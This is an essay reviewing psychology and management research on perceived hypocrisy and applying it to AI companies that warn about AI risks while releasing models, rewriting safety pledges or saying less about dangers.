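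Effron and colleagues advise leaders to say in advance why a commitment may be hard to keep, so that they seem less self-righteous if they later break it. But a safety policy full of exceptions may sound worse when it is published than an absolute promise, and a company that makes the absolute promise faces the consequences of breaking it only later, if at all. Companies therefore have a reason to promise too much even when they suspect they will have to back down.

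### Who gained and who suffered

*Do as I say, not as I've done* (Effron and Miller, 2015) examines how people respond to someone who warns others against a misdeed they once committed. In six experiments, a replication and a follow-up study, observers thought such advisers had more right to give advice if they had suffered for the misdeed. Observers also thought the advisers who had suffered were less hypocritical and less self-righteous, and the people receiving their advice reacted with less anger.

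Effron and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a scientist who built her career on "p-hacking", making choices during data collection and analysis that produce impressive but false results, and who now campaigns against it. If p-hacking won her tenure, awards and a book deal, she seems to be enjoying both the benefits of misconduct and the satisfaction of condemning it. People are readier to listen if it left her with a ruined body of work and trouble getting grants.

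An AI company that warns about its own products looks more like the scientist with the book deal. Its position is probably worse, since she has stopped p-hacking and the company is still building AI. The research also suggests that a company could gain some standing by giving up revenue for safety, if outsiders can see the loss. However, the people in these experiments had suffered for something they already regretted, whereas the company would be accepting a smaller profit while continuing to build AI.

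### Moral and practical reasons

The reason a company gives for promising to pause matters if it later changes its mind. It can say that pausing is right, or that a disaster would ruin its business. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), summarized in Medical Xpress' *Mind changing can be risky* (2017), ran 15 online experiments with more than 5,500 Americans. Participants read about political or business leaders who had reversed a position. In one story, a politician who had opposed same-sex marriage, either out of respect for tradition or because changing government systems would cost too much, later supported it. Participants thought the leaders who had started from a moral position were more hypocritical, and in most of the experiments also less effective and less worthy of support. This was true even of participants who agreed with the new position.

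The researchers tried hard to eliminate the effect. They told participants that the leader didn't depend on popular support and so had no reason to pander, and they had some leaders appeal to the same moral value before and after the change, but neither made a difference. It helped a little when leaders said that they had gone through a personally transformative experience or that outside forces had made the change unavoidable. Leaders who gave these explanations kept their support but still looked more hypocritical. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, where Kreps worked, reported that blaming outside circumstances helped less than describing a transformative experience.

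When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it attributed the change largely to outside forces. If people judge companies as these participants judged leaders, that explanation would have helped Anthropic more in keeping support than in keeping its reputation for consistency.

This result warrants caution. *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (Fritz, 2023), a philosophical critique, argues that such studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. Real companies publish long explanations, and a reader can check whether the reasons existed before the change became convenient. In *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), researchers attribute much of the effect to surprise, because people don't expect anyone to abandon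 a moral conviction. When participants knew that someone had happened to overhear moral arguments against their old position, the reversal surprised participants less and seemed less hypocritical.

If moral language makes an inconsistency look hypocritical, a company could protect itself by giving practical reasons for its promises. If surprise is the cause instead, confident promises are risky even when the reasons are practical, since the researchers found that people seemed more hypocritical when they went against a belief they had stated confidently than one they had stated with doubt. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power contained no moral language, but it was very definite.

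### Blatant and doubtful wrongs

A good record sometimes protects people from condemnation. In an experiment that Effron and colleagues describe, a White executive promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. In one version, he privately explained that he thought Black people were unsuitable for management. Participants judged him more hypocritical, and condemned him more as a result, if he had previously spoken up for racial equality. In another version, he said that the two weakest performers happened to be Black. His past support for racial equality then made participants condemn him less, because it made this explanation more believable. Past support for gender equality had no such effect.

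*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) found that good deeds in an unrelated area could excuse even a blatant wrong. For instance, participants were more forgiving of sexual harassment when the harasser had fought teenage drug use.

A reputation for safety could therefore help an AI company in doubtful cases and hurt it in clear ones. OpenAI's release of Astra was a doubtful case, because outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether the model's safeguards were enough. People who already thought OpenAI careful would be inclined to trust its judgment. The superalignment team's shortage of computing power was closer to a clear case, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount and the team reportedly received far less. OpenAI's earlier talk of safety would lead people to judge that shortfall more harshly.

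### Differences between countries

Most of this research comes from the United States. In *Hypocrisy and culture*, Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018) tested whether people react as strongly to inconsistency in countries whose cultures put more weight on relationships and social roles. They argued that a person there who publicly supports a value may seem to be fulfilling an obligation to others rather than showing off.

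In the first study, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read about employees who had done something wrong, such as a journalist who plagiarized. They rated how strongly they condemned each employee, both before and after learning that the employee had previously campaigned against the same misdeed. On a six-point scale, condemnation rose from 4.29 to 4.82 among the Americans and fell from 4.69 to 4.31 among the Indians.

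In the second study, with 378 people, this difference was not statistically significant, although Americans saw more selfish motives behind the preaching than Indians did. The researchers suspected that they had weakened the effect by asking participants to explain the employee's motives before the final rating, which may have brought to mind explanations less familiar in their culture. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

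A third study, with 357 students, supports the original finding. The students judged an employee who broke a law on vacation. At work, the employee had campaigned against the same offense, campaigned against a different one, or worked on a campaign that involved no preaching. The contradiction increased condemnation by 1.36 standard deviations among Americans, 0.83 among Japanese students and 0.61 among Indonesians. Finally, 228 business students from 46 countries rated a recent manager. Those who thought the manager's words and deeds matched better also trusted the manager more. This link was about three times as strong for the United States as for Venezuela, the countries at the two ends of the scale.

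People in every sample except the Indian ones clearly objected to the inconsistency, though to different degrees. AI companies publish the same warnings and sell much the same products around the world, so the same release may cause less offense in Jakarta than in California.

### An AI company's explanation, step by step

Suppose a company says, "This could be catastrophic, and we build it because others will." Applying the experiments' results to this statement is an inference, because none of the experiments involved an AI company and the wrongs in them were mostly everyday ones, such as speeding or downloading music.

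A listener first has to see a gap between a company's warnings and its releases. Someone who takes "catastrophic" to mean that nobody should build the technology will see one immediately, but someone who thinks it means that only careful people should build it may see none until the company does something careless.

When listeners see a gap and ask why it exists, the company's wording helps it. The company admits that it is building the thing it fears, so nobody can later expose this as a secret. On Jordan's evidence, listeners should judge it no more harshly than a company that builds the same technology and never mentions the danger. The company also gives outside pressure as its reason. Such pressure helped the leaders in Kreps's study keep their support, though people still thought them hypocritical. Those leaders had changed position, unlike a company that has said the same thing from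 the start. But the excuse works only if listeners believe it, and a leading company is itself one of the "others" that its competitors cite as their own excuse.

Profit makes the charge of hypocrisy more likely, because a company that earns a fortune from the technology resembles the scientist who kept her awards. Moral language also makes it more likely. Companies that argue others will build AI anyway usually add that they will build it more responsibly than their rivals. This is a claim to deserve trust and to judge others, and listeners will check whether the company has earned it. The admission about building AI won't protect a company from charges of hypocrisy over weak safeguards or lobbying against regulation, just as confessing to an unrelated misdeed didn't help the hypocrites in Study 5.

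Even a perfect admission has a limited effect. Participants judged honest hypocrites as favorably as silent wrongdoers, but still thought the honest hypocrites had done wrong. A listener who believes that nobody should risk other people's lives will condemn the company for building the technology, and may condemn it more because it can't claim it didn't know the risks.

The company could weaken the charge of hypocrisy further by dropping the moral claim and saying, "We build this because it pays, and it may be dangerous." It would then claim almost no unearned credit. But if people punish a company more for openly holding low standards than for failing to meet high ones, as they did with individuals in the studies of lying, this admission might leave the company worse off.

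## Why the order and timing of words and actions matter

Most experiments on hypocrisy describe a person who preaches and then misbehaves. People judge the same person less harshly if the misbehavior comes first. Barden, Rucker and Petty (2005), whose work Effron and colleagues review, asked participants to judge a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio but had unsafe sex. Participants saw the student as more hypocritical when they read that the talk came before the unsafe sex than when they read that it came after.

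The researchers' analysis suggests that the order mattered because, when the lapse came first, participants tended to infer that the student had "turned over a new leaf" and come to see why safe sex was important. They couldn't easily infer that about a student who lapsed after giving the talk.

Barden, Rucker and Petty found this order effect in three studies, which covered healthy living as well as safe sex. It appeared even when the speaker had argued against safe sex and then practiced it. That result is hard to explain with the theory that hypocrites claim moral credit they haven't earned, since arguing against safe sex earns little credit. Apparently a statement only has to set a standard for the speaker's own behavior, and the standard need not be admirable.

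People seem less hypocritical when they speak against a behavior after engaging in it rather than before, but they can still seem hypocritical. Effron and colleagues think that people who have reformed have more right to preach than those who still misbehave, because they have felt guilty, made amends or worked to change. If so, the order matters mainly as evidence of a change of heart, and people who then return to their old behavior destroy that evidence.

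Whether people believe that someone has changed depends partly on whether that person belongs to their own group. *Order of actions mitigates hypocrisy judgments for ingroup more than outgroup members*, a 2014 paper by Barden, Rucker, Petty and Rios, reports three experiments in which people judged members of their own or another group, defined by gender in some cases and political party in others. When the lapse came before the preaching, members of the observer's own group benefited more, because observers were readier to believe that they had changed for the better. When a politician preached first and lapsed afterwards, both supporters and opponents saw hypocrisy. Effron and colleagues suggest that the hypocrisy is then so obvious that even people who want to overlook it struggle to do so.

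Loyalty may still reduce the penalty in that order. Participants in the climate hypocrisy experiments penalized members of their own political camp less, though the experiments did not compare the two orders.

### Companies that do good and harm

People judge companies in a similar way. Effron and colleagues report that Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) compared companies that violated an existing social responsibility policy with companies that adopted the policy after the violation. The companies that had the policy first seemed more hypocritical, though the late adopters also faced some accusations of hypocrisy. In another study, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that a company seemed less hypocritical if it had acknowledged in advance that it might fall short, whether the policy or the violation came first.

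A company can also do good and harm at the same time. Yue, Tao and Ferguson (2023), in *The joint effect of corporate social irresponsibility and social responsibility*, included this case in two experiments with 361 and 291 American adults. They varied the order of a company's good and bad conduct, whether both concerned the same area, and how committed the company was to its good works. According to a summary by the Institute for PR, which publishes public relations research, the order affected most of the reactions they measured, including how hypocritical the company seemed and whether participants would criticize it to others or protest against it. Participants reacted more negatively when a company did good and harm together than when its good works followed the harm.

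People saw a company that did good and then did harm as much more hypocritical when both were in the same area. On a scale from 1 to 7, its perceived hypocrisy was roughly 5.5, compared with 4 when the harm was in a different area. The company's level of commitment made almost no difference. When the good works came first and the harm was in the same area, a company with low commitment scored 5.23 and one with high commitment scored 5.22.

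These numbers are discouraging for a developer that hopes its safety spending will earn it some patience. If one company gives money to schools, another funds safety research, and both then carelessly release the same model, the second company would probably seem more hypocritical, and increasing its research budget might not help. People could still think better of the second company overall, because perceived hypocrisy is only one part of a reputation.

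### When the company is not to blame

The best time for a company to speak may depend on why it fell short. A 2022 experiment tested this by giving 420 participants, nearly two thirds of them students, invented stories about a Chinese company. In some versions, the company was clearly at fault. It boasted of safe food but used cheap waste oil, or it claimed to protect the environment but used packaging that did not meet environmental standards. In others, events outside its control had interfered. It had donated only 500,000 of a promised 10 million yuan because the departments receiving the money were corrupt, or it had stopped planting trees because the local government had announced its own plan.

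In some stories the company also announced a new donation two months before the inconsistency came to light. In others it did so two months after, and in a third set it announced nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to complain about the company, speak badly of it or urge others to boycott it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a more hostile response.

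| Reason for the gap | Donation announced before | Donation announced after | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own misconduct | 4.30 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Events outside its control | 2.92 | 3.55 | 3.50 |

A company that had misbehaved gained only from a donation it announced afterwards, and announcing it earlier did no better than silence. A company that had been unlucky gained only from the earlier announcement. The researchers argue that a late donation looks like an attempt to make amends if the company is guilty, but like an attempt to please the public if it was unlucky. Participants' anger, contempt and disgust followed the same pattern.

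The timing of the announcement changed the averages by about 0.4 to 0.6 points, less than the reason for the gap did. Some of the difference between the two rows may be unrelated to hypocrisy, because food made with waste oil is more alarming than a donation shortfall. The company had made public claims about its values in every version, so the experiment tested the timing of an extra announcement and did not repeat Barden's comparison.

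AI companies usually blame the gaps between their warnings and their releases on competitors, slow governments or immature science. A listener who accepts this explanation should give weight to safety work the company did beforehand and little to announcements it makes afterwards. A listener who thinks the company chose to cut corners should do the opposite. A safety pledge made afterwards could therefore reassure the company's critics but make its sympathizers suspicious.

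### Talk that runs ahead of action

Speaking early is a liability in the order-effect experiments, but Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020) argue in *Timely Hypocrisy?* that it can also be useful. They object to judging a company only by whether its words match its conduct today. They point out that talk is itself a kind of action, since people promise, warn and apologize by speaking. They use the term *aspiration* for talk that describes a standard a company can't yet meet. Such talk gives the company's staff a goal and its critics a text to quote.

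Christensen and colleagues argue mainly against Nils Brunsson, an organization theorist who thinks that talk in one direction often makes up for action in the other. For instance, a company sets up a gender equality council, which reassures everyone and lets the company postpone doing anything about equality. Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens. Hershey, Mars and Nestlé all expressed support for ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depended on child labor.

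But they deny that talk generally replaces action. They cite a study of the oil company Shell in which idealized language about sustainable development drew the company into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to revise some practices. Other research suggests that a policy adopted purely for show can become real if outsiders use it to pressure the company. Effron and colleagues describe a similar effect inside organizations. In one study, employees performed better when their leaders stressed the value of diversity, even though the organization wasn't particularly diverse, apparently because the employees took the words as a goal.

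This evidence shows that aspirational talk can work, but not how often it does. Christensen and colleagues argue mostly from theory, and their cases are mixed. They describe Shell as a company that talk helped to change, but also as one whose "Net Zero Emissions" ideal seems inconsistent with its business.

They distinguish aspiration from *deferment*, in which a company keeps its ideal but delays acting on it, typically saying "we are not there yet but we are working on it". The oil company Total, for example, justified cooperating with Burma's military dictatorship by claiming it had to be there to bring about positive change. AI companies reason in much the same way when they say they must build advanced models to make the industry safer, since they too do the criticized thing now and offer a benefit later.

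Companies also manage their pasts by avoiding or playing down an embarrassing record (*evasion*) or by retelling it in a more flattering way (*re-narration*). An AI company would be re-narrating if it dropped a firm promise and then said the promise had always been conditional.

### How long a company can defer

Christensen and colleagues ask how much inconsistency people should tolerate, "and for how long". They set no limit, but they want to avoid a company that is always "becoming" and never "arriving". Their conditions are that the company explains its delays publicly, accepts updated timetables, and documents the steps it takes, including those that don't lead straight to the expected results. Outsiders should take the goal seriously enough to demand these things.

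This doesn't set a fixed number of years, since some goals are harder than others. But well before its deadline, a company can lose the defense that it is still working toward the goal. OpenAI's superalignment pledge runs until July 2027 but came without a schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell a slow start from a broken promise. But the report that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power did count against the company, since a refusal is hard to describe as progress.

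A goal with a date is easier to believe. If Anthropic had missed the date it set for its automated jailbreak finder, outsiders would have noticed. It would be harder for them to tell whether the goal was easy or whether the company had judged its own success generously.

The hardest case is a delay that lasts until someone else acts. If Anthropic's rivals never adopt the measures it recommends for the whole industry in its 2026 policy, Anthropic can put them off forever without contradicting itself. Whether the company is trying to end the delay, for example by supporting binding rules for both it and its rivals, is then a better test than how long the delay has lasted. A company that says it is waiting for such rules while lobbying against them can no longer use the wait as a defense, even if the wait began recently.

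Delay can also do more harm in AI than in some of the cases that Christensen and colleagues discuss. In 2010 Nestlé, under criticism for deforestation linked to its palm oil, announced that it would switch to certified sustainable oil by 2015. A late switch would still have helped the remaining forest, but better security would come too late for model weights that thieves had already copied.

Judging companies too soon can also do harm. Christensen and colleagues warn that if every unmet ideal brings an accusation of hypocrisy, companies will stop stating ideals, and critics will have less to hold them to. For example, nobody can accuse an AI developer of breaking a safety framework that it never published. If the public punishes only inconsistency, it rewards the least ambitious companies, provided they make no public commitments.

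### Warn, then release

When a company warns about AI and then releases a more powerful model, its words and actions come in the order that Barden's participants judged more harshly. The warning and the release also concern the same area, which raised the scores in Yue's experiments. Taken at face value, these results predict that even the company's admirers will see some hypocrisy.

The student on the radio was telling people how to behave, but a warning doesn't necessarily do that. A surgeon who explains that an operation could kill the patient, and then operates, is not a hypocrite. The order effect should therefore be strong only if listeners interpret the warning as a rule, such as "nobody should build this yet".

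AI companies' warnings differ in this respect. OpenAI was closer to the surgeon when it announced, two days before release, that Astra had reached the Critical level, because it was describing the dangers of a product people were about to use. The 2023 extinction statement called for making the risk a global priority, which sounds like a rule but doesn't say who should follow it. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down set a clearer standard for his own company, so a fast release would contradict it more directly.

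A company would have a weak defense if it said it had only called the technology dangerous and never claimed to be virtuous, because Barden found the order effect even for speakers who had argued against safe sex. It would do better to show that its warning was never a rule against building AI.

### Release, then warn

A company is better off warning about a model after releasing it than before. The research predicts that listeners will judge the company less harshly if they think it learned something from the release and changed its behavior. People who leave a company fit this description better than the company does, because a researcher who helps build advanced models, resigns and then speaks out has stopped doing the work the warning is about. A company that warns about its models and keeps selling them is more like a student who gives the talk on safe sex but doesn't change their own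 behavior.

The 2014 experiments suggest that this order would also divide the audience. People who identify with the company would tend to see an honest developer reporting what it had found. Its opponents would be more likely to doubt that it had really changed its mind and to suspect another motive, such as advertising or a wish to keep new competitors out. But AI companies don't have members as political parties do, and many people have no loyalty to any of them.

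Delaying a warning would be bad for the public even when it helps a company's image. If OpenAI had said nothing about Astra's hacking abilities until after the release, it might have seemed less hypocritical, but people defending computer systems would have had less notice. These experiments measure how people see a speaker, so they give no reason for a company to hold back a warning that people could act on.

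### Promise, then rewrite

None of these experiments tested a company that changes its promise shortly before it would have to keep it. Strictly speaking, the company's later actions don't contradict the new promise, so the judgment depends on whether observers hold the company to the old promise or the new one.

*Intergenerational Hypocrisy* (2026) found that people hold an organization to what an earlier generation of its members preached. So when a company replaces a two-year-old policy, its audience will probably remember the original.

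A confident promise should make matters worse, because breaking it is more surprising. Teeny, who discusses the research on surprise in Kellogg Insight, cautions those judging the act: "Just because it is surprising doesn't change the act itself". Readers who took Anthropic's pause commitment as permanent were bound to be more surprised by the 2026 rewrite than readers who had noticed the terms for amending it, though the policy change was the same for both.

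Evidence from Wagner, Lutz and Weitz suggests that advance acknowledgement should help, but a company has to make it plain. Effron and colleagues describe a study in which an employee showed reluctance, then agreed in front of others to meet a deadline, and missed it. Participants from the United States, India and Taiwan all thought him less true to his word for missing it, and the effect was strongest among the Americans. One explanation is that Americans took the promise literally and gave less weight to the reluctance. A footnote or a general clause about future amendments may likewise do little to protect a company's credibility if its headline promise sounds absolute.

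How far in advance a company revises a promise probably matters as well. Observers can believe that a company has learned something if it rewrites a rule years before the rule applies, but self-interest is the more obvious explanation if it does so just as the rule is about to become burdensome. The timing of Anthropic's change to its research-automation threshold in February 2026 looks suspicious on this view. But a late revision can also be innocent, because a company may not discover that a threshold is badly defined until it has a model close enough to test against it. Observers could better distinguish the two explanations if companies published their doubts about a rule as soon as they had them.

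### Restrain first, explain later

A company can also hold back a model, or delay training one, and explain why afterwards. It has then given something up before asking for credit, which should protect it from the charge of claiming credit it hasn't earned. Some evidence suggests that a good record helps later. In two experiments, *Corporate social responsibility and hypocrisy* (2019) found that when a firm did something irresponsible, consumers saw it as warmer if it had a strong record, and were less inclined to suspect an ulterior motive or call it hypocritical. But this was true only of consumers with strong beliefs about corporate responsibility. Similarly, the Chinese company's earlier donation helped only when the later failure was not the company's fault.

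The weakness of this sequence is that outsiders can't see a company refraining from something. A reader who learns later that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development can't easily tell whether the reason was safety, a software bug or a shortage of chips. Announcing the restraint beforehand would make it easier to check, but the announcement would also be a promise, and breaking it would make the company seem more hypocritical.

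Restraint also affects how people judge what comes next. If a company holds back one model for safety and then releases another carelessly, it has done good and then harm in the same area. That combination scored roughly 5.5 out of 7 in Yue's research. The company would have to stay careful to keep the benefit of its earlier restraint.

### Repeated warnings and releases

All four sequences simplify what AI companies do. Participants in the experiments mostly judged a single statement and a single lapse, but a large developer may issue several warnings and release several models in a year. Almost every release follows one warning and precedes another, so observers can choose which to put first. A supporter can start with an old release and see a company that has since grown more careful, while a critic can start with the warning and see a company that ignored its own advice. Christensen and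 colleagues point out that anyone who judges an organization has to select a few events from its past, and that others may select different ones.

Repetition should also make a change of heart harder to believe. A company can plausibly learn from one release that it needs to be more careful, but by the fifth round of warnings and releases, the public has good reason to think that this is how the company normally operates. The closest match in the experiments may then be the company in Yue's study that did good and harm at the same time, which drew more negative reactions than one that did harm and then good. This match is loose, because a warning is not a good deed like a donation, and many people see nothing wrong with releasing a new model.

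## Evidence from real companies

The behavior of shareholders and employees is better evidence than an experiment that companies are harmed when their actions don't match their words. Shareholders who sell and employees who resign give something up, whereas volunteers in an experiment lose nothing by calling a company hypocritical. Researchers have looked for such harm mainly in executive pay, environmental policy and charitable giving, so their findings apply to AI companies only by analogy.

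### Investors

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a set price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. In the mid-2000s, many American companies were found to have backdated options. They recorded an earlier grant date, when the shares were cheaper, which gave the executive an instant profit. *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy* (Janney and Gove, 2011) examines how share prices responded to the scandal. Effron and colleagues report that share prices fell further at companies whose existing social responsibility programs covered corporate governance (how a company is run and supervised) than at companies whose programs covered something else.

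This agrees with Yue's experiments, in which a company seemed more hypocritical when it did good and harm in the same area. But shareholders can punish a company without judging it morally. If they had paid extra for shares because the company seemed well governed, they learned from the scandal that they had overpaid. The companies also chose their own programs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

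Investors sometimes reward a company for words it never acts on. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied ten years of data on more than 400 American corporations, from a period when shareholders were pressing boards to tie chief executives' pay to results. Many boards responded with long-term incentive plans, which pay executives only if the company meets profit targets over three to six years. Companies in the study announced 197 of these plans but made no awards under 102 of them.

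Westphal and Zajac measured each company's *excess return*, the amount by which its shares beat those of companies with similar risk, over the two days around the mailing of the announcement. They also recorded whether the company had said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders'.

| What the company did | Explained the plan this way | Did not | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
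| Made awards under the plan | 2.15% | 1.44% | 1.85% |
| Made no awards | 2.83% | 1.37% | 2.13% |

Share prices rose about as much for the unused plans as for the ones companies put into practice, and the right explanation helped in both cases. The gains on unused plans were still there about a year later. They also appeared at companies where pension funds and other large institutions owned much of the stock, so small investors weren't the only ones who responded to these plans.

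These investors may not have noticed the gap. Companies usually announced a new plan and its first awards in the same document, so a careful reader could have seen that the awards were missing. But Westphal and Zajac do not assume that investors knew how often companies left such plans unused. The backdating misconduct, by contrast, was in the news. Together, the two studies suggest that investors punish a gap when somebody exposes it and may otherwise reward the company for its promise.

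The unused plans also took pressure off the companies. Large investors wanted chief executives to stop chairing their own boards, and the odds of a company later making this change were less than half as high with an unused plan as with no plan. Powerful chief executives may have resisted both the awards and the reform, which could also explain the difference, although Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how much control the board had beforehand. An AI company's safety framework could similarly reduce pressure from legislators if they delay a law because the framework was published, without checking whether the company follows it.

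### Customers

Ioannis Ioannou, George Kassinis and Giorgos Papagiannakis studied whether customers are less satisfied with companies that promise more than they deliver. They followed 202 American companies from 2008 to 2016, and the trade publication Apparel Insider covered their study in *Greenwashing harms customer relations*. The satisfaction scores came from a national index that rates companies out of 100, based on interviews with roughly 180,000 customers a year.

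To measure the gap, the researchers took the share of certain green product policies that a company had declared and subtracted the share of related actions it had carried out. In 2016, for example, the office supplier Staples had declared one of the two policies and carried out one of the three actions, so its score was 0.5 minus 0.33, or 0.17. Scores could range from −1, for a company that had carried out every action but declared no policies, to 1, for a company that had declared every policy but carried out no actions.

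When a company's gap widened by one point, its satisfaction score fell by 0.9 points on average. Few gaps were close to that wide. A more typical difference of about a quarter of a point would lower satisfaction by only about a quarter of a point, in a sample whose scores ranged from 56 to 89. The effect also faded quickly, as the link between satisfaction and the previous year's gap was weaker and might have been due to chance.

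The researchers then looked at policies and actions separately. Companies that declared more policies had less satisfied customers, but carrying out more of the actions made no detectable difference. The researchers interpret this as a penalty for promising too much. But nobody asked the customers whether they knew about the gap, so they may have been reacting to something else about companies that adopt such policies. In a separate experiment with 415 people, participants rated an invented appliance maker as much more hypocritical if it had failed to carry out its green policies (5.28 on a 7-point scale, against 2.97). However, the researchers had told them about the failure, and most real customers probably never hear of one.

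The gap had no measurable effect on customer satisfaction at companies with very valuable brands, and companies known for innovation and good products had similar protection. A business that uses an AI model because it writes good code may likewise stay satisfied after the developer weakens a safety promise. The leading AI companies could therefore lose credibility without a drop in sales.

The researchers told Apparel Insider that a company is better off promising three things and delivering all three than promising eight and delivering six. The advice makes sense for a company protecting its image, but the public gets twice as many kept promises from the company that delivers six.

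### Employees

Employees can compare a company's public statements with what they see at work. Most of the research on how they react to inconsistency concerns individual managers. In the studies that Effron and colleagues review, employees who think a manager often says one thing and does another are less committed to the organization, miss more work, are more likely to leave and are less willing to go beyond their formal duties.

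*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (Simons, Leroy and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of the available studies. It compared the effects of a leader's consistency between words and deeds with those of moral integrity, which means having good values as well as acting on them. Consistency had the stronger effect on trust and on how well people did their jobs. One likely reason is that employees know what a consistent manager wants from them. The data fitted this explanation, and the paper attributes better performance partly to clearer communication and partly to better attitudes.

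If the same holds for companies, staff might trust an AI developer that always follows modest safety rules more than one that keeps rewriting admirable ones. But people who already dislike their manager may remember more broken promises, so researchers who survey the same employees about both can't easily separate cause from effect.

*Scrooge Posing as Mother Teresa* (Scheidler, Edinger-Schons and colleagues, 2018) examines how employees respond when their company does more for outsiders than for its own staff. The title comes from an accusation against Walmart, which spent $1 billion on outside causes in 2013 while paying some of its workers so little that they needed food stamps. In a survey of 3,410 employees from many industries, those who thought their employer did more for outsiders were more likely to call it hypocritical, felt more emotionally exhausted and were more inclined to quit.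 In company records, with 1,902 observations, more employees left when a company's outside efforts exceeded its internal ones.

The turnover data make this some of the best evidence that such gaps harm companies. But the company records don't show whether employees thought their employer was hypocritical, and badly paid people have a reason to leave whether or not their employer gives to charity. Scheidler and colleagues also compared two kinds of conduct, rather than comparing what companies said with what they did. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be paying for safety research at universities while leaving its own safety team without enough computers.

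Employees expect more of a company that presents itself as a moral leader. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter describe a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. Its ambitious goals raised employees' moral expectations, and when it fell short of those goals, some employees saw this as hypocrisy. The study covered a single company, chosen for its unusual ideals, so it shows how disappointment can develop but not how common it is.

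AI companies with a safety mission have the same difficulty, because some of their staff joined for the mission. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained publicly that the superalignment team was short of computing power, which outsiders had no other good way to learn. His complaint shows how much a disappointed employee can harm a company. Employees may therefore affect an AI company's credibility out of proportion to their number, since they are often the ones who expose a gap to investors and the public.

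### When a good reputation makes things worse

Lewin and Warren (2024), in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility), found that people gave a company less benefit of the doubt if it had behaved responsibly for years, the opposite of what they had predicted. They ran an online experiment about two real companies with 450 people, nearly all of them in Britain. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, had ranked first in a poll on the reputations of 100 American companies, and Monsanto, an agricultural company, had ranked 98th.

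Each participant learned how one of the companies had ranked and saw charts, supposedly from its own report, that showed its social record improving. A third then read that *Forbes* had found no progress toward the company's goals, another third read that the company had spent over $3 million lobbying against limits on carbon emissions, and the rest read no news.

The bad news raised Clorox's perceived hypocrisy by about 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, but Monsanto's by only 0.5 to 0.6. People who saw more hypocrisy were less willing to buy from the company, invest in it or work for it. Whether the company had missed its goals or lobbied against them made no significant difference. However, participants heard no excuse for the missed goals, so they might have accepted a good one.

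Clorox lost more because, without the bad news, participants thought better of it than of Monsanto. People who already consider a company hypocritical have less room to raise their hypocrisy rating. So the experiment does not show that a company would be better off with a bad reputation. It also compared only two companies, which differ in many ways besides their credibility.

Part of the reaction may have been to the bad news rather than to inconsistency, because the comparison group read no bad news. In an earlier experiment by Lewin and Warren, some people in the comparison group read bad news that the company had confirmed, and the difference in perceived hypocrisy was much smaller, at 4.34 against 3.81.

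These results seem to conflict with the finding that admired companies kept their customers happy. But that study measured admiration for products, while the poll that ranked Clorox and Monsanto covered ethics and citizenship. People can still like a product after they lose respect for the company that makes it. Lewin and Warren suggest another explanation, that a good reputation protects a company more from events it couldn't have prevented than from events it controlled.

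Anthropic is better known for safety than most of its rivals, so it should expect a sharper reaction when it weakens a promise. The anger over its rewritten pause commitment fits this, and a developer that had never seemed cautious would probably have faced less anger. The angriest people are also likely to be those whose good opinion Anthropic has worked hardest to earn, such as safety researchers and its own staff. Even after losing some trust, Anthropic may still be more trusted than a company that nobody trusted in the first place.

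### Companies that keep quiet

A company can avoid looking hypocritical by saying less about its good conduct. Carlos and Lewis (2018) found that some companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a well-known environmental certification, did not publicize their membership. Effron and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companies may hide good news that clashes with their own harmful conduct, such as damage to the environment. Lewin and Warren add that a company may also worry that advertising a certification would make a future scandal look worse.

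This evidence is limited because Carlos and Lewis had to infer the fear of seeming hypocritical from which companies stayed silent, and companies stay silent for many reasons. A marketing department may think customers don't care about the index, or may have something better to advertise.

AI companies have a similar reason to say less about danger. Suppose a developer's tests show that its next model could help people break into computer systems. If the company publishes a warning and releases the model, critics will ask why it is selling something so dangerous. It could avoid that criticism by holding the model back, which might cost a great deal of revenue, or by leaving out the warning, which would cost almost nothing. Because the warning mostly benefits other people, a company that considers only its own interests will warn too little, and every accusation of hypocrisy makes silence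 more attractive. Careful companies would feel this pressure most, because they publish more than their rivals and, if Lewin and Warren are right, also lose more from each contradiction.

Companies can also keep talking about safety but change what they say, for instance by describing their safety work as good business. Lewin and Warren cite research by Hafenbrädl and Waeger, who found that people saw more hypocrisy in companies that claimed moral reasons for their good works than in companies that gave practical ones. A company might also replace a firm promise with a goal, which it can miss without breaking its word.

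A company can also admit its failures, though the benefit is limited. Lewin and Warren asked 338 students to compare two situations in which a magazine reported that a company's social record was getting worse. In one, the company's own report claimed the record was improving, and in the other it admitted the decline. The students tended to prefer the company that admitted it, mostly because it seemed honest. But the study didn't include a company that said nothing. In Jordan's experiments, people who admitted to doing what they condemned were judged no more favorably than people who kept quiet, so a company that cares only about its image gains little by confessing.

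The leading AI companies show little sign so far of warning less. OpenAI's warning about Astra and Amodei's two essays all appeared in autumn 2026, after both companies had been accused of hypocrisy for years. Warnings may bring benefits that an environmental certificate doesn't, such as influence over new laws or, if the marketing theory is right, a reputation for having very powerful products.

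AI companies have changed their promises more than their warnings, as their rewritten safety frameworks show. Fear of being accused of hypocrisy would lead a company to loosen its promises, but so would fear of losing to competitors. The reason Anthropic gave is much closer to the second. However, at least one defender of its rewritten policy expected fear of hypocrisy accusations to weaken future promises.

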